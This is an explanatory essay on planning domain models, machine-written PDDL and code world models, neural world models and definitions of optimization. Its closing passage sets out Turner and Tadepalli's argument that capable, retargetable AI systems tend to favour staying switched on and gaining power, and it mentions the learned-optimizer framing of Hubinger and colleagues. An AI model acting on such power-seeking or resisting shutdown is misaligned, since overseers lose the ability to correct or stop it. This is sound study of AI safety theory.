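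Renaming everything doesn't affect LAMA, because the physics and the goal stay the same. The language models use what the names mean, which presumably gives them part of their advantage when the names are sensible. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a well-known domain even without its names. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had before the renaming, so memory can't explain most of its success.

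Gemini 3.1 Pro's strengths also differ from LAMA's. With the original names, Gemini solved all 45 Spanner problems and LAMA solved 15. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, LAMA solved 34 and Gemini solved 16. Like the classical planners, the language models accept all of these domains without any change to the engine, and their success depends heavily on the domain.

A classical planner thus accepts any task written in the notation it supports and, with a complete search and unlimited time and memory, will find a plan if there is one. Even this generality has practical limits, since the Python planner couldn't read two of the ten domains from the 2023 competition's learning track. Planning speed also varies widely between domains. In the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed per problem, Fast Downward with FF's heuristic solved all 90 problems in an elevator domain but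 only 12 of 90 in Floortile. Better guidance can narrow such gaps, and programs can now produce much of it with little effort, but only from an existing domain model.

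## Can a machine supply the new model?

Programs can help build the domain model too, either by inferring it from examples or by translating a description into PDDL or ordinary code.

### Learning from plans that worked

*Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT* (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) describes ARMS, a program that infers the preconditions and effects of actions from example plans. ARMS can work without a record of the states between actions. Another account of the system, *ARMS*, explains that having people label every state by hand would cost far too much in real applications.

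ARMS counts which actions tend to occur together. In the parcel robot's plans, `drop` nearly always follows `pick`, so `pick` probably makes something true that `drop` needs, perhaps `holding`. ARMS turns such guesses into logical constraints and gives more weight to those based on more frequent patterns. Some constraints will conflict, so a solver looks for the model that satisfies the constraints with the greatest total weight. The resulting model was meant to be a draft for human editors to refine.

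LOCM, which Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013) present in *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*, needs only the names of the actions and the objects they involve. Nobody has to supply predicates, an initial state or a goal. An earlier paper on the system, *Acquisition of Object-Centred Domain Models from Planning Examples*, gives the assumption behind it: actions change the state of objects, and an object must be in a certain state before an action can use it. For the parcel, the inference goes roughly like this:

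1. `pick` takes the parcel from one state to another, and so does `drop`.
2. After a `pick`, the next action that involves the same parcel is always `drop`. The state after `pick` is therefore the state that `drop` needs.
3. After a `drop`, the next such action is always `pick`, so the parcel alternates between two states.
4. The room in a `drop` is always the room in the next `pick`, so one of the two states includes a room.

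This recovers most of what the hand-written model contains about parcels. But LOCM doesn't give the two states meaningful names, so anyone writing a goal about a parcel has to work out which state means the parcel is on the floor.

The original LOCM also uses only one set of states per object. A door that the robot can lock and paint doesn't fit, because its lock and its colour change independently. In *Generalised Domain Model Acquisition from Action Traces*, Cresswell and Gregory let one object have several sets of states.

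LOCM needs many example plans, according to *A study of synthesizing artificial intelligence (AI) planning domain models*. Opmaker2 needs only one, but someone must also supply part of the domain model. Both require someone who already knows how to do the task, which is a problem if the task is new.

ARMS and LOCM learn from successful plans, which makes some preconditions very hard to find. Suppose someone records the parcel robot's plans on days when every door is unlocked. The plans would look the same whether or not `move` needs an unlocked door. Recording the states as well doesn't solve the problem, because the lights may also have been on before every move. If the program makes every such fact a precondition, the robot won't move in the dark, but if it leaves them all out, the robot will run into locked doors. Telling the two facts apart requires a move in the dark, a failed move at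 a locked door, or someone who already knows that the robot can't go through locked doors.

The theory has improved a great deal since then. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) builds on a recent result that a program can correctly and efficiently learn a STRIPS model from action sequences alone. Those sequences had to include details that an observer might not record, such as the room that the robot leaves when it moves. Gösgens and colleagues allow for some missing details and partly visible states, and work out when a program can still learn an equivalent model. But their guarantees are for sequences that come from a hidden STRIPS model. A real corridor isn't one, so the guarantees don't cover wet floors.

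### Drafts from a language model

Language models are another possible source of domain models, since their training text includes a lot about doors, floors and kitchens. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions in three domains: a household robot, parcel logistics and changing tyres. (One of the colleagues was Kambhampati, who had proposed model-lite planning in 2007.) Their procedure was:

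1. Give GPT-4 a description of the domain and of one action, examples from another domain, and a list of the fluents defined so far, which starts empty.
2. GPT-4 writes the action's preconditions and effects, and describes any new fluent in English.
3. Repeat this for every action, and then go through all the actions again, because an early action may need a fluent that a later one introduced.
4. A validator reports syntax errors. People look for factual errors, with an English translation if they don't know PDDL, and GPT-4 revises the model in response to their comments.

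Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's drafts, 53 of them in the household domain. Three were syntax errors and 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. GPT-4 corrected all 56 after 59 messages of feedback. The finished models contained 433 parameters and facts, so most of each draft was usable. GPT-3.5's drafts contained more than 350 errors, and it couldn't fix all of GPT-4's errors when Guan and colleagues asked it to.

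GPT-4 omitted some conditions that are obvious from everyday experience. For example, its action for picking up an object didn't require that nothing be stacked on top, although its list of fluents already included stacking.

With the corrected models, Fast Downward solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics ones. Every failure came from errors in the goal, which GPT-4 had also translated from English. Language models now do this smaller job fairly well. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six of them on informal requests from video game testers, and all six got more than 92% right. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. If a mistranslated goal is still well formed, a planner can return a valid plan for the wrong goal.

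### Files that parse and models that are right

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on 101 domains. The language models were given descriptions that listed each domain's fluents and actions, but they had to work out the preconditions and effects themselves. DeepSeek R1 did best. A standard parser could read 72.3% of its files at first and 89.1% after three rounds of syntax corrections.

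Hu and colleagues also compared the files' contents with reference models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of generated preconditions that are correct with the share of reference preconditions that the file includes. R1's score for preconditions rose from 57.6 to 65.0 with the corrections. Files that don't parse seem to count as zero, so the average among files that did parse fell from about 80 to 73. The corrections allowed more files to parse, but these additional files were evidently worse than the rest. When Hu and colleagues examined one language model's errors by hand, they found that most were omitted preconditions or effects.

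Superficial checks miss this kind of error. In *Agent2World* (2025), the method whose output looked most like the reference text produced files that ran only 45.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues also had people and a language model look for errors in the same generated models. Agreement between the two was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

F1 can be too strict, because two models can be equivalent even if their authors chose different preconditions. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, therefore compare models through their plans. They find up to 100 plans per problem with each model and test them in the other model. The score is:

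**½ × (share of reference plans that work in the generated model + share of generated plans that work in the reference model)**

Suppose a generated model for the parcel robot includes `unlock` but doesn't make an unlocked door a precondition of `move`. Every reference plan still works in the generated model, because unlocking a door first doesn't invalidate a plan. But most plans made with the generated model send the robot through locked doors and fail in the reference model, so the score isn't much above 50%. If a generated model has too many preconditions, its plans work in the reference model, but reference plans can fail in it. Even a score of 100% doesn't prove the models are equivalent, since Oswald and colleagues used only five evaluation problems per domain and another problem might expose a difference.

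On eight domains, gpt-5-mini averaged 54% without feedback and 72% with the best kind of feedback. The best combination of language model and feedback for perfect scores used gpt-5-nano and achieved them in 46 of 160 runs. gpt-5-nano is a small language model, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably do better.

The reference model supplied two kinds of feedback. Plan feedback is a message that a plan known to work fails in the language model's draft. It can't expose a missing precondition, because a plan that works with the right preconditions also works with fewer. ARMS and LOCM have trouble finding missing preconditions for the same reason. Landmark feedback can expose one, because the language model gets a message if every real plan includes `unlock` and the draft's plans don't. For gpt-5-mini, averages were slightly higher with landmark feedback (71–72%) than with plan feedback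 (64–68%), although the margins of error overlap.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the checking. It describes a language-model agent that writes both PDDL files from an English description, runs a validator and Fast Downward on them, and chooses what to fix next. A separate language model compares each plan with the description and points out steps that wouldn't work. Laule and colleagues then ran the final plans in simulators that the agent couldn't use. The table gives the results for 106 problems in four domains. NL2Plan is a 2024 pipeline that follows a fixed sequence of steps. All rows except Gemma's use DeepSeek V4 Flash.

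| System | Files don't parse | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder with Gemma 4 31b | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |

When a plan fails, the files have usually passed every formal check, but the world model is still wrong. This happened 9 times with the plan reviewer and 28 times without it. In a new domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs, removing the reviewer reduced the success rate from 93% to 40%. Language models often wrote files that let the arm take a ring from underneath another one, much the same omission as GPT-4's in 2023.

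PDDLCoder writes a new domain model for each problem, and a successful plan shows only that the model was good enough for one goal. Laule and colleagues do not claim that their generated models are equivalent to the reference models. Someone who wants to change the goal later would need better evidence than one successful plan.

These tests all need a correct reference to compare the new model with. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a new domain has neither a reference specification nor a reference record of how things should behave.

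### Rules as programs

A domain model can be a program instead of a PDDL description. Such a program, called a *code world model*, takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and a standard search algorithm can plan by running it. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) defines the model's accuracy as the share of recorded transitions that it predicts correctly.

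Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tried this on ten games, including four that they invented so that the language model couldn't have learned them in training. For each game:

1. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and records of five games.
2. Gemini wrote a Python program that computes the legal moves, the result of each move, the score and when the game ends.
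3. They automatically turned the recorded moves into tests, and Gemini revised the program until it passed them all or used up its budget, which was 500 calls to Gemini in the hardest case.
4. To play, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many continuations, ran 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

In the five games without hidden information, the programs were correct, and the search played about as well with them as with the real rules. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games.

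Gin rummy was the main failure. After 500 calls, the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of the transitions in new games wrong, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to the game's complicated scoring. The system did well against Gemini, mostly because Gemini played very weakly and often forfeited.

The English rules of a game already contain most of its domain model, so writing the model is in large part translation. The recorded games came from random play, and a rule that matters only in a well-played endgame may never come up in five such games. In Hand of war, one of the invented card games, the programs passed every test drawn from the recorded games but got about 2% of the transitions in new games wrong.

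The translation costs very little. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the method on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, with fees of about $2 for all its experiments. In Connect Four, search using the generated rules beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. These games are so well known that the language model hardly needed the rules. As the paper's title indicates, a program can pass its checks and still lose.

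### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves, and plan. People can solve all of the games.

Exploring can lower an agent's score, because every exploratory action counts towards it, as *Tycho* (2026) notes. In the preview version of ARC-AGI-3, each new level also introduced new mechanics, so the domain changed repeatedly during a game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

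*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its current hypothesis about the game as a Python program. After each change to the program, the agent checks it against all earlier observations, and it regularly replaces special cases with simpler general rules. McCarthy disliked models that people could extend only by "brain surgery", but this is less of a problem when a machine makes the changes and can test them immediately.

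Scores have risen quickly. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the language model scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare systems under the same conditions.

The score measures model-building and goal-finding together. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities that the benchmark requires. A low score can mean that the agent misunderstood how the pieces move, or that it understood this perfectly but didn't know the goal. A high score suggests that the agent managed both, but it doesn't show that the agent wrote an explicit model, since *Tycho* mentions systems in which this is optional. Researchers could separate the two abilities by telling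 agents the goal in half of the games and comparing the scores.

### Writing is cheap, checking less so

The earlier cost formula treated the work on a domain model as one quantity, M. Splitting it into writing (W) and checking (C) gives a cost per goal of:

**(W + C)/n + G**

For many domains, W is now little more than the price of some computing time. C has fallen much less. To check their models, Guan and colleagues had graduate students, Oswald and colleagues had reference models, and Laule and colleagues had simulators. Someone with a new domain would have to find or build an equivalent. A machine-written model for Remote Agent would have needed at least as much testing as the one its engineers wrote.

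If writing a model takes almost no effort, a system can generate a new one for every goal, as PDDLCoder does. But each model then serves only one goal, so the checking must be repeated for every goal. This is fine for a game, where developers can skip most of the checking and accept an occasional loss, but for a spacecraft it still makes more sense to check one model thoroughly and reuse it.

Missing qualifications are especially hard to check for, but language models help because they have much of the common-sense knowledge McCarthy wanted to put in a database. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 only minimal descriptions of the household actions, it produced sensible preconditions for them, with about 45 errors in total. A language model could easily list many things that might stop the parcel robot, including wet floors, but it can't determine from a general description of the task which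 of them occur in a particular building.

Somebody has to find out a warehouse's exceptions, either by asking the people who work there or by letting the robot try. A failed experiment only lowers a score in ARC-AGI-3, but in a warehouse it could damage the robot or delay a day's deliveries, so the owner may well prefer to pay someone to write the exceptions down.

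## Can one learned world model serve many goals?

The owner could record the robot's camera and motors for a few weeks and train a neural network to predict what each action leads to, instead of paying someone to write down the warehouse's exceptions. Nobody would have to choose fluents or list preconditions. Such a network is a *neural world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use the term "world model" for video generators and for systems that predict actions along with observations. The owner would then want to give the robot new goals without retraining the network.

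### Where the goal enters

Many neural world models have two main parts. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*. A predictor takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between each prediction and the encoding of the image that the camera recorded next. To plan, the planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs the predictor on each, scores the predicted results and carries out the start of the best sequence. It then plans again from a new image.

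A *reward predictor*, an additional network that estimates the reward for each predicted state, can specify the goal. Each new goal then requires new examples with reward labels. With a *goal image*, the planner encodes a photograph of the desired result and prefers action sequences whose predicted latent state is close to that encoding. A text instruction is usually another input to the network, so the training data must pair instructions with recordings.

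### Learning only what the task rewards

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with three learned functions:

```
s⁰     = h(observations)       the present situation as a latent state
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, action)       the reward and the next latent state
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)                 promising actions and expected future reward
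```

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that MuZero trains its model to predict the observed rewards and to match its predicted values and actions to the results of real play and search. The latent state doesn't have to predict the next image. The aim is a *value-equivalent* model, which predicts future reward accurately and can ignore everything else.

Suppose the parcel robot learns such a model from rewards for delivering the parcel to A, and each episode ends on delivery. Once the parcel is in A, no more reward is available, whichever room the robot is in. The model can therefore represent three states as one. If the goal changes to taking the parcel on to B, the robot's location matters, because the rest of the plan takes three steps from A and five from C. A new reward predictor can't recover the location if the latent state doesn't contain it.

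In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The predictions were almost perfect over a few steps of the agent's own behaviour, but got worse over longer sequences and for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

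MuZero's policy network assigns probabilities to actions without searching, and its search normally favours actions with high probabilities. When He and colleagues removed this bias, search with the learned model did much worse than search with the true rules in the pole task and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. With the bias, search improved on the policy network's choices in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout.

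He and colleagues didn't change the goals in these experiments. But a new goal often requires behaviour that was rare under the old one, and the model's predictions were worst for rare behaviour. The policy network wouldn't help much either, since it favours actions that were good for the old goal. They tested only one kind of model on three small tasks, and they warn against applying their results directly to models trained with other objectives.

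### Learning first and choosing the goal later

A *reward-free* model learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the goal is given only at test time, as an image. The same encoder processes this image, and the planner scores each action sequence by how far its predicted latent state is from the goal's.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this method to real robot arms. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of general video by predicting hidden parts of it. Researchers then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This video included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or for success. The robot acts as follows:

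1. Encode the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. Sample 800 possible actions, predict the result of each, and measure its distance from the goal.
3. Sample again near the best actions, for ten rounds in total.
4. Carry out the chosen action, take a new image and repeat. Planning each action takes 16 seconds.

The test arms were in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, and the model received no further training there. The robot always reached the position in the photograph. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, which learned by imitating demonstrations and also accepts goal images, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so ten percentage points is a difference of two trials.

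A new goal required photographs but no training. Picking up and placing an object took three photographs, showing it in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place. The planner spent a fixed number of steps on each. Someone had to divide the task into these stages, so the photographs contained guidance on how to do it as well as the goal.

Someone also has to produce the desired result before photographing it. For *RoboJEPA* (2026), researchers did this by running the arm through a set motion and putting the object in its gripper by hand. A photograph may also specify more than the goal requires, since a picture of the parcel in B includes a position for the robot. GPS had much the same limitation until Ernst and Newell let a goal be a set of constraints.

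Newer planners need fewer photographs. The system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) plans at two levels, one in larger steps than the other, and was trained on about 130 hours of robot video. Given a single photograph of the final result, it picked and placed a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%, with new objects and in new settings. Single-level planners failed at this task. The RoboJEPA planner also works from one final image, and its success rate generally rises with model size.

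Even with the right photograph, the planner needs a good measure of how close it is to the goal. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2% of robot-arm tasks and in none of those that involved placing an object. Prediction errors weren't the only reason, because even when researchers computed the distance from real images, it didn't match the gripper's actual distance from the goal very well. A different predictor raised the success rate to 58.3%, and Slot-JEPA, which represents the scene as separate objects, reached 86.1%. The distance measure serves as a heuristic, so a poor one can make the search fail even when the goal is correct.

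Some goals can't be expressed in a photograph. A USB plug can look as though it is in the socket when it isn't. *FeelWorld* (2026) reports that, in 40 trials per task, a real robot inserted the plug 37.5% of the time when it planned with V-JEPA 2's visual distance, and 75% of the time when it used a model that also predicted touch. As with the red door, the robot needs another kind of observation before anyone can state the goal properly.

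In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) added rewards after training the world model. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to predict 2,541 hours of recorded play in the video game Minecraft. Hafner et al. then used event records to label when players had completed any of 20 tasks, and trained a reward predictor on these labels. The agent practised entirely inside the model's predictions, without access to the game.

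Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent based on Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, learned by imitating the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

The part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the future doesn't receive the task label, because Hafner and colleagues wanted its predictions to depend on the agent's actions but not on the agent's current task. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds tend to turn up whenever the task is to find diamonds. Switching between the 20 tasks only requires changing the label. Adding a twenty-first would require reward labels and more training, but not another 2,541 hours of play.

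### New rooms, new grippers and broken robots

Learned models can also cope with some changes to the domain. V-JEPA 2 worked in new laboratories, although the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand. The robot's base was often outside the picture, so the model had trouble inferring the direction of a movement.

*DexLatentWorld* (2026) tested a model in simulation with grippers absent from its training data. The model succeeded in all ten trials of stacking a cube and of moving a milk carton, both of which started with the object already in the gripper. It succeeded in eight of ten trials of pushing a cube and in five of ten when it first had to get behind a puck. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model that adapts to a new robot from 30 minutes of recorded play.

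*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) studies a robot whose objective stays the same after deployment but whose actions may have different effects. The method uses new experience to update only the part of the world model that predicts transitions, and keeps the old reward predictor. This is possible because the model has separate parts for what happens and what is desirable, much as a planner has a separate domain model and goal.

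### What a competent agent must have learned

Many agents choose actions directly, without an explicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, a world model can be reconstructed from its choices.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, where the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time, and the agent's choices aren't random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth*, n, is the length of the longest sequence. The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent's chance of achieving a goal can fall below the best possible agent's, as a fraction of the best agent's chance. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80% of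 the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the parcel robot slips on one in ten attempts to cross a wet floor, and a researcher wants to find this figure without watching it cross:

1. Choose a number k and offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can flash a green light and then slip at most k times in its next 100 attempts, or flash a red light and then slip more than k times.
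2. Watch only which light it flashes. The robot can't control whether it slips, so a competent robot picks the more likely outcome.
3. Repeat with larger values of k. The robot flashes red at first and switches to green when k reaches the median number of slips.
4. If it switches at k = 10, the chance of slipping is about 10%.

A researcher can estimate the probability P of any result of any action in this way. The error is at most:

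**√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))**

For P = 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An agent that achieves very deep goals even a tenth as often as the best agent must contain a fairly accurate world model. At depth 1, the theorem by Richens and colleagues gives no useful bound. They also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without having learned the probabilities.

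The bound is weak for rare events. If the robot slips once in a thousand attempts, then even with δ = 0 the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.004, more than four times the true rate. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still miss the kind of rare exception that causes the qualification problem.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions because they failed completely at some goals, but the extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully observe. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires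 δ below one half and gives a less accurate model.

The theorem doesn't show that the model is a separate component, or that the agent uses it to plan. Someone following Wentworth's proposal would still have to find a search process to retarget, and the agent might not have one. The recovered model also covers only the states and actions of the original environment. If those states don't include colours, competence at every possible goal in that environment doesn't imply that the agent's model can distinguish red doors from other doors.

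The theorem also doesn't cover new dynamics. Richens and colleagues combine it with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a warning light is on whenever the floor is wet. A robot pursuing goals in that building may only need to know that the two go together. If someone unplugs the light, the robot also needs to know that this won't dry the floor. The distinction between changing the goal and changing the domain is therefore also useful for agents without a written domain model.

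### When the planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, but a prediction can be favorable only because the model is wrong. *Model exploitation* occurs when the planner chooses a plan whose predicted success depends on such an error.

Suppose the warehouse robot has recorded 2,000 trips along the main corridor, 95% of them successful. It has also tried ten shortcuts through a storage area, three times each. Each shortcut's true success rate is 50%. The shortcuts didn't matter when all the destinations were on the corridor. A new destination lies beyond the storage area, and the planner now compares all the routes by their recorded success rates.

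Any particular shortcut has a one in eight chance of a perfect record, but there is a 74% chance that at least one of the ten does. The planner will then choose one with a perfect record over the corridor, and its chance of arriving will be 50% instead of the corridor's 95%. This happens even though the recorded rates are correct on average, because the planner chooses the highest of several unreliable estimates.

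An *uncertainty penalty* makes the planner prefer routes with more evidence. If the penalty subtracts 0.5/√(number of trips) from each success rate, a shortcut with a perfect record scores 0.71 and the corridor scores 0.94, so the robot takes the corridor. A neural network has no simple count of trips, so researchers often train several networks on the same data and use their disagreement as the penalty. In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues tested a penalty based on the uncertainty estimates that the networks output. They took recordings of simulated robots running and changed the goal to jumping or running at an angle. Their method scored higher on both new goals than a similar one without the penalty.

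The penalty also makes the planner avoid good shortcuts that it has rarely tried, and only further data can correct this. A shortcut that works half the time has about a one in a million chance of keeping a perfect record over twenty more trips. About ten of those trips would fail, but the owner only has to test routes that the planner would choose.

Results from Dreamer 4 suggest that more data can improve a world model's predictions in new settings. When trained only on video of Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model made poor predictions for the Nether, an underworld full of lava. Hafner and colleagues then added video of the Nether and another unfamiliar region, without any record of the players' actions there. On two measures of image similarity, the new model closed 76% and 80% of the gap between a model trained without action records and one trained with complete records. The researchers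 did not test whether an agent could reach new goals in these regions.

Researchers can also keep the planner close to familiar behaviour. In V-JEPA 2's tests, researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. MuZero's bias towards its usual actions has a similar effect. He and colleagues found that it reduced prediction errors along the sequences the search explored in the pole task. But this works less well if a new goal requires unfamiliar behaviour.

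Model exploitation resembles the failure caused by a missing qualification. In both cases, the search selects a plan because the model leaves out what is wrong with it. For example, if a PDDL model doesn't include locks, the planner may choose a short route through a locked door over a longer open one.

PDDL models and learned models differ in how people can find and fix the mistake. Someone who discovers the locked door can add a fluent and a precondition to the PDDL file, and the correction applies to every door. A neural network has no line to edit, and more training on one door may not carry over to another. However, people can look for gaps in the training data to see where a learned model is likely to be wrong. They can't find errors in a PDDL file this way, because its mistaken omissions look the same as facts that its author left out for good reason.

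### Changing the goal with a prompt

A user can give a language-model agent a new goal by typing it into the prompt, without changing the network's weights. What the model learned from its training text, about locks, customs forms and much else, serves as a domain model. If this knowledge covers the new task, nobody has to write anything except the goal.

A user can also change the domain through a prompt, by adding a sentence such as "The doors are locked and the key is in B" without reading or rewriting anything else. McCarthy wanted a formalism that could be extended this way. But a language model may fail to use the sentence or may infer the wrong thing from it, whereas a planner always applies the preconditions in its domain file.

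Some language models depend on familiar vocabulary more than others. Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in their planning tasks but kept the full domain model and the goal in the prompt, and GPT-5 lost far more of its successes than the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-3's games are a harder test because the prompt doesn't supply the rules or the goal, but the newest systems do much better on them than those of early 2026. Unfamiliar environments are still harder for language-model agents than familiar ones, but the gap has narrowed quickly.

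The evidence from robots is less encouraging. Researchers build a *vision-language-action model* by adapting a network trained on images and text to produce movements from camera images and instructions. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines the "grounding gap" as the difference between what such a model knows about language and what it can reliably do in the physical world. According to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, vision-language-action models generalize well to new meanings but struggle with unfamiliar motions in new environments.

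In RoboJEPA's real-robot comparison, the vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but never in a task that only required lifting an object, although lifting is part of picking and placing. RoboJEPA's planners, which took their goals from images, had some success on every task. A robot may therefore be unable to carry out an instruction even if it is easy to type and describes a simple movement.

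*World-action models* such as DreamZero are designed to reduce this gap by starting from a network trained on video and predicting future images and movements together. A text instruction influences both predictions, whereas in Dreamer 4 the task label can't affect the predicted future. Some methods for unfamiliar tasks also adjust the model's memory or weights at test time, which is more than a change of prompt. *Zero-WAM* (2026) avoids these adjustments by giving the robot a video of a person doing the task. The video shows the motions as well as the result, so it supplies some of the domain model along with the goal.

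## Is ease of changing the goal a good definition of an optimizer?

Researchers have no accepted formal definition of optimization and tend to feel that they know an optimizing system when they see one, according to the wiki page *Defining optimization*. One possible definition of an optimizer is a system that will pursue something else if someone swaps its goal. Few people who write about optimization define it quite that way, but the definition is appealing because a line of text can give a planner or a language-model agent a new goal.

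### What the definitions require

Flint's definition depends on convergence, and *The ground of optimization* treats retargetability as one of three further measures. The others are robustness (how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large) and duality (how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is acted on). The ball in the valley therefore meets the definition even though it scores badly on retargetability.

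Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization without changing the goal. The measure needs only a preference ordering over outcomes and a way to count them. It compares the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the number of possible outcomes. After the parcel robot has delivered its parcel, it is in one of the three states out of twelve that satisfy its goal, which is 2 bits of optimization. If it delivers twenty parcels, it is in one of 3 states out of about 80 billion, or roughly 35 bits. A robot with the destination soldered into its circuits would get the same score for the same deliveries.

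By this count, the robot also gets 2 bits if the parcel was in A all along and the robot did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such measures, includes a default distribution in its set-up, which describes what to expect if nobody acts. This helps with cases like the parcel's, but the set-up still doesn't require a replaceable goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Planning algorithms fit this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. An explicit objective is presumably easier to replace than an implicit one, but the definition doesn't require the objective to be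 easy to replace.

Only Wentworth gives retargetability a central place, and he uses it to characterize general-purpose search, which is narrower than optimization.

### Retargetability as mathematics

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability formally. Take a decision procedure with adjustable settings θ, such as the utility it assigns to each outcome, and two sets of outcomes, X and Y. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks something in X. A permutation φ shuffles the settings, for example by swapping the utilities of two outcomes. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from X to Y if there is a single φ such that, for every θ:

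```
if  f(X | θ) > f(Y | θ)   then   f(Y | φ·θ) > f(X | φ·θ)
```

Suppose the parcel robot assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three rooms and delivers the parcel to the room with the highest utility. Let X contain only room A, and Y contain B and C. Swapping the utilities of A and B is a suitable φ, because whenever A had the highest utility, B now has it. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, two send the parcel to A and four send it to B or C.

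Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is simply retargetable from X to Y, at least as many of the shuffled settings favour Y as favour X. A running agent can reach more outcomes than a switched-off one, so they expect most settings of a capable, retargetable system to favour staying on and gaining power.

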